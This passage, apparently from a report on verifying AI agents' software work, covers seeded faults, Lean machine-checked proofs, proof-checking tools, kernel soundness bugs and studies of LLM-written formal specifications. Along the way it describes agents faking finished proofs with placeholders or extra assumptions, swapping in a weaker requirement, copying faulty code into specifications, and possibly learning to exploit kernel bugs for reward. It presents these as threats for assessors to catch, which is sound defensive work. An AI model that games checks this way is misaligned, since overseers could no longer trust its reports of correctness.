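The study also reports the time and cost of the agents' tests. Claude Opus 5, whose tests caught the most faults, took 37 minutes and cost $10.56 per application. GPT-6 Astra came second, taking about 12 minutes and costing $2.18. Having an agent write tests is therefore cheap compared with an engineer's time, but the assessor still has to pay for seeding the faults and running the tests against each one.

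Seeding faults from the requirements can also reveal missing code. An engineer trying to make the pump keep running after a blockage would look for the stop command to delete and find that there isn't one. A tool that only alters existing lines would never reveal this.

### Certificates and machine-checked proofs

Tests only sample a program's behaviour, but a proof can cover every input. A proof is also useful when nobody trusts its author, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can check them by multiplying. The factors are a certificate, meaning information that lets someone confirm a result without repeating the search.

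A machine-checked proof works the same way. A person or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Anyone can run the kernel to check the Lean proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026, without having to trust those systems.

A proof check has to be set up carefully because an author can make a bad proof look finished. For example, the proof can rest on a placeholder called `sorry`, or on an extra assumption that makes the result trivial. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

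For such proofs, the guide recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trusted first writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem but leaves the proof blank, and the agent submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and then checks three things outside it:

- The theorem and every definition it uses match the challenge exactly. An agent couldn't quietly redefine "motor stopped" to mean "alarm on".
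- The proof uses only the assumptions that the challenge permits.
- The kernel accepts the proof. In its strictest mode, comparator runs several kernels that different people wrote.

### When the checker is wrong

Checkers can have bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts how Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Nanoda had an unrelated bug.

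The bug was hard to reach by accident because the author had to bypass Lean's normal input checks and send a definition straight to the kernel. But an AI model that is rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to do that. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two people bet on whether this will happen. The one who expects it argues that reinforcement learning "consistently produces models that cheat".

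Faults can also lie in parts of the system that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that fed random inputs to a formally verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The test exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run. The proof remained valid because it was about the compression code.

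These cases weaken the guarantee but don't make it worthless. A kernel is one fixed program that many people can examine, and fixing a bug in it protects every later check. An assessor who relied on the agent's own account would have to judge each new account from scratch.

### A valid proof of the wrong requirement

A more serious limit for the pump is the statement that the proof establishes. The approved requirement and the agent's version might look like this in formal terms:

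- Approved: if the line is blocked at time *t*, the motor is off by *t* + 2 seconds.
- Agent's version: if the line is blocked at time *t*, the alarm is on by *t* + 2 seconds.

The pump's code satisfies the second statement, so an agent could prove it and every kernel would accept the proof. According to The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that the statement is the intended one.

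Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this kind of mistake happens. They gave three models a written requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification. The programs included 500 correct ones and 903 wrong ones, all originally written by people in programming contests.

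Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that the researchers classified as faithful to the requirement. Most of the others failed to verify for some different reason, such as a badly written specification. But some wrong programs did pass, and the results are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio:

| Model | Correct programs that verified | Wrong programs that verified | Likelihood ratio of a successful proof | Belief after a proof (from 80%) |
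|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 (25.2%) | 33 of 903 (3.7%) | 6.9 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 (15.6%) | 69 of 903 (7.6%) | 2.0 | 89% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 (14.6%) | 83 of 903 (9.2%) | 1.6 | 86% |

These proofs are all valid, but for the weakest model, a proof is barely better evidence of correctness than passing poor tests. A failed proof is also weak evidence that a program is wrong, because proofs failed for most correct programs too.

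For every model, most of the wrong programs that passed had a specification that copied the faulty behaviour (27 of 33 for GPT-5.5). The rest had a specification too vague to exclude the fault.

One of the study's examples shows why an agent told to get a proof accepted would do better to copy the code into the specification. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that grows one layer at a time, and the correct program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it used that formula as the specification, and the verifier accepted it at once. When it also saw the requirement, it wrote a specification that described how each layer adds cells. This was closer to the requirement, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof.

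The models ran with their extended reasoning turned off, so current models in normal use would probably do better. An automatic method classified the specifications and agreed only moderately with human judgement, but the counts of programs that passed verification don't depend on that classification.

### How often specifications are too weak or wrong

A specification can also be true of the right program and still leave too much unspecified. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (*DafnyCert*, 2026) examined 3,910 verified methods from two collections written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. They found that 3,323 of the specifications (85%) allowed more than one output for the same input.

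One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. Silva and colleagues replaced the method with one line that always returns 0, and Dafny verified the replacement too. The original returns 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

The replacement program and the input form a certificate of weakness, since anyone can verify both programs and run them. To show that a specification is strong, the tool tries to prove in Dafny that the specification allows at most one output for each input. The tool produced certificates automatically for 91% of the methods.

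The 85% comes from benchmark programs, so it may not apply to real projects. Some specifications also leave a choice open on purpose, such as which of two equally short routes to return. But the problem also occurs in real systems. Silva and colleagues cite IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification didn't require it to process each request exactly once. Researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

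A certificate that the specification is strong wouldn't help with the pump. If the agent's function controls only the alarm, and the specification fixes exactly when the alarm sounds, only one output is possible, so the specification would be strong even though it doesn't cover the pump.

People also write wrong specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs in Lean. They judged 80 of its 161 human-written reference specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. A company therefore still needs to check formal requirements that people write.

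Other studies give very different success rates for models:

- Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested models on 164 small tasks. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed all the checks for 28%. But the checks required proofs about many test cases, and the best model could complete these for only 30% of the specifications that experts had written. The 28% therefore mostly reflects how hard the proofs were.
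- *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that its specification generator matched the written description in 97.4% of cases. It also found problems in 16 of the benchmark's 188 reference specifications.
- Sosso and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an arguably valid specification for 159 of CLEVER's 161 tasks, though that verdict came largely from the agent itself.
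- In *Re:Form* (2025), 60 of 115 failures that the researchers analysed came from specifications weaker than intended.

The high success rates come from tasks where the model worked from a clear description. The low rate in the study by Wang and colleagues comes from models that were also given faulty code. An agent that specifies its own work is in the same position, so it makes sense to write and approve the formal requirements before anyone writes the code.

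Reviewers can check a formal requirement against concrete cases, including some it should reject. In one such case for the pump, the line is blocked and the alarm is sounding, but the motor is still turning. The approved requirement rejects this case, while the agent's version accepts it. A reviewer who can't read formal logic can still decide whether the case should be accepted.

### What each method answers and what it costs

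The methods cover different weaknesses, so an assessor may need several of them for a dangerous requirement.

| Method | Did the event happen? | Is the record accurate? | Does it support the claim? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool qualification | No | Yes, for what the tool measures | No | 14 to 76 objectives, for each project and tool version |
| Protected run with signed results | Yes, if the service is secure | Yes, for the version tested | No | A hardened build service, which usually means significant changes to existing systems |
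| Held-out tests | Only in a protected run | Only in a protected run | Yes, if their author read the requirement correctly | Writing the tests, hiding them and replacing some after each round |
| Seeded faults | Only in a protected run | Only in a protected run | Partly, by showing which faults the tests miss | Creating realistic faults, and a test run for each one |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, because anyone can repeat the check | Yes, apart from bugs in the checker | Only if the formal statement matches the requirement | Formalising the requirement and finding a proof, which often fails |
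| Certificate of weakness or strength | Yes, because anyone can repeat the check | Yes, apart from bugs in the checker | Partly, by showing whether the specification is vague | Computing time, and manual work where the tool fails |
| A person comparing the test or formal statement with the approved requirement | No | No | Yes, if the person reads both carefully | Perhaps a minute for a simple requirement, but far too long for every row of a large matrix |
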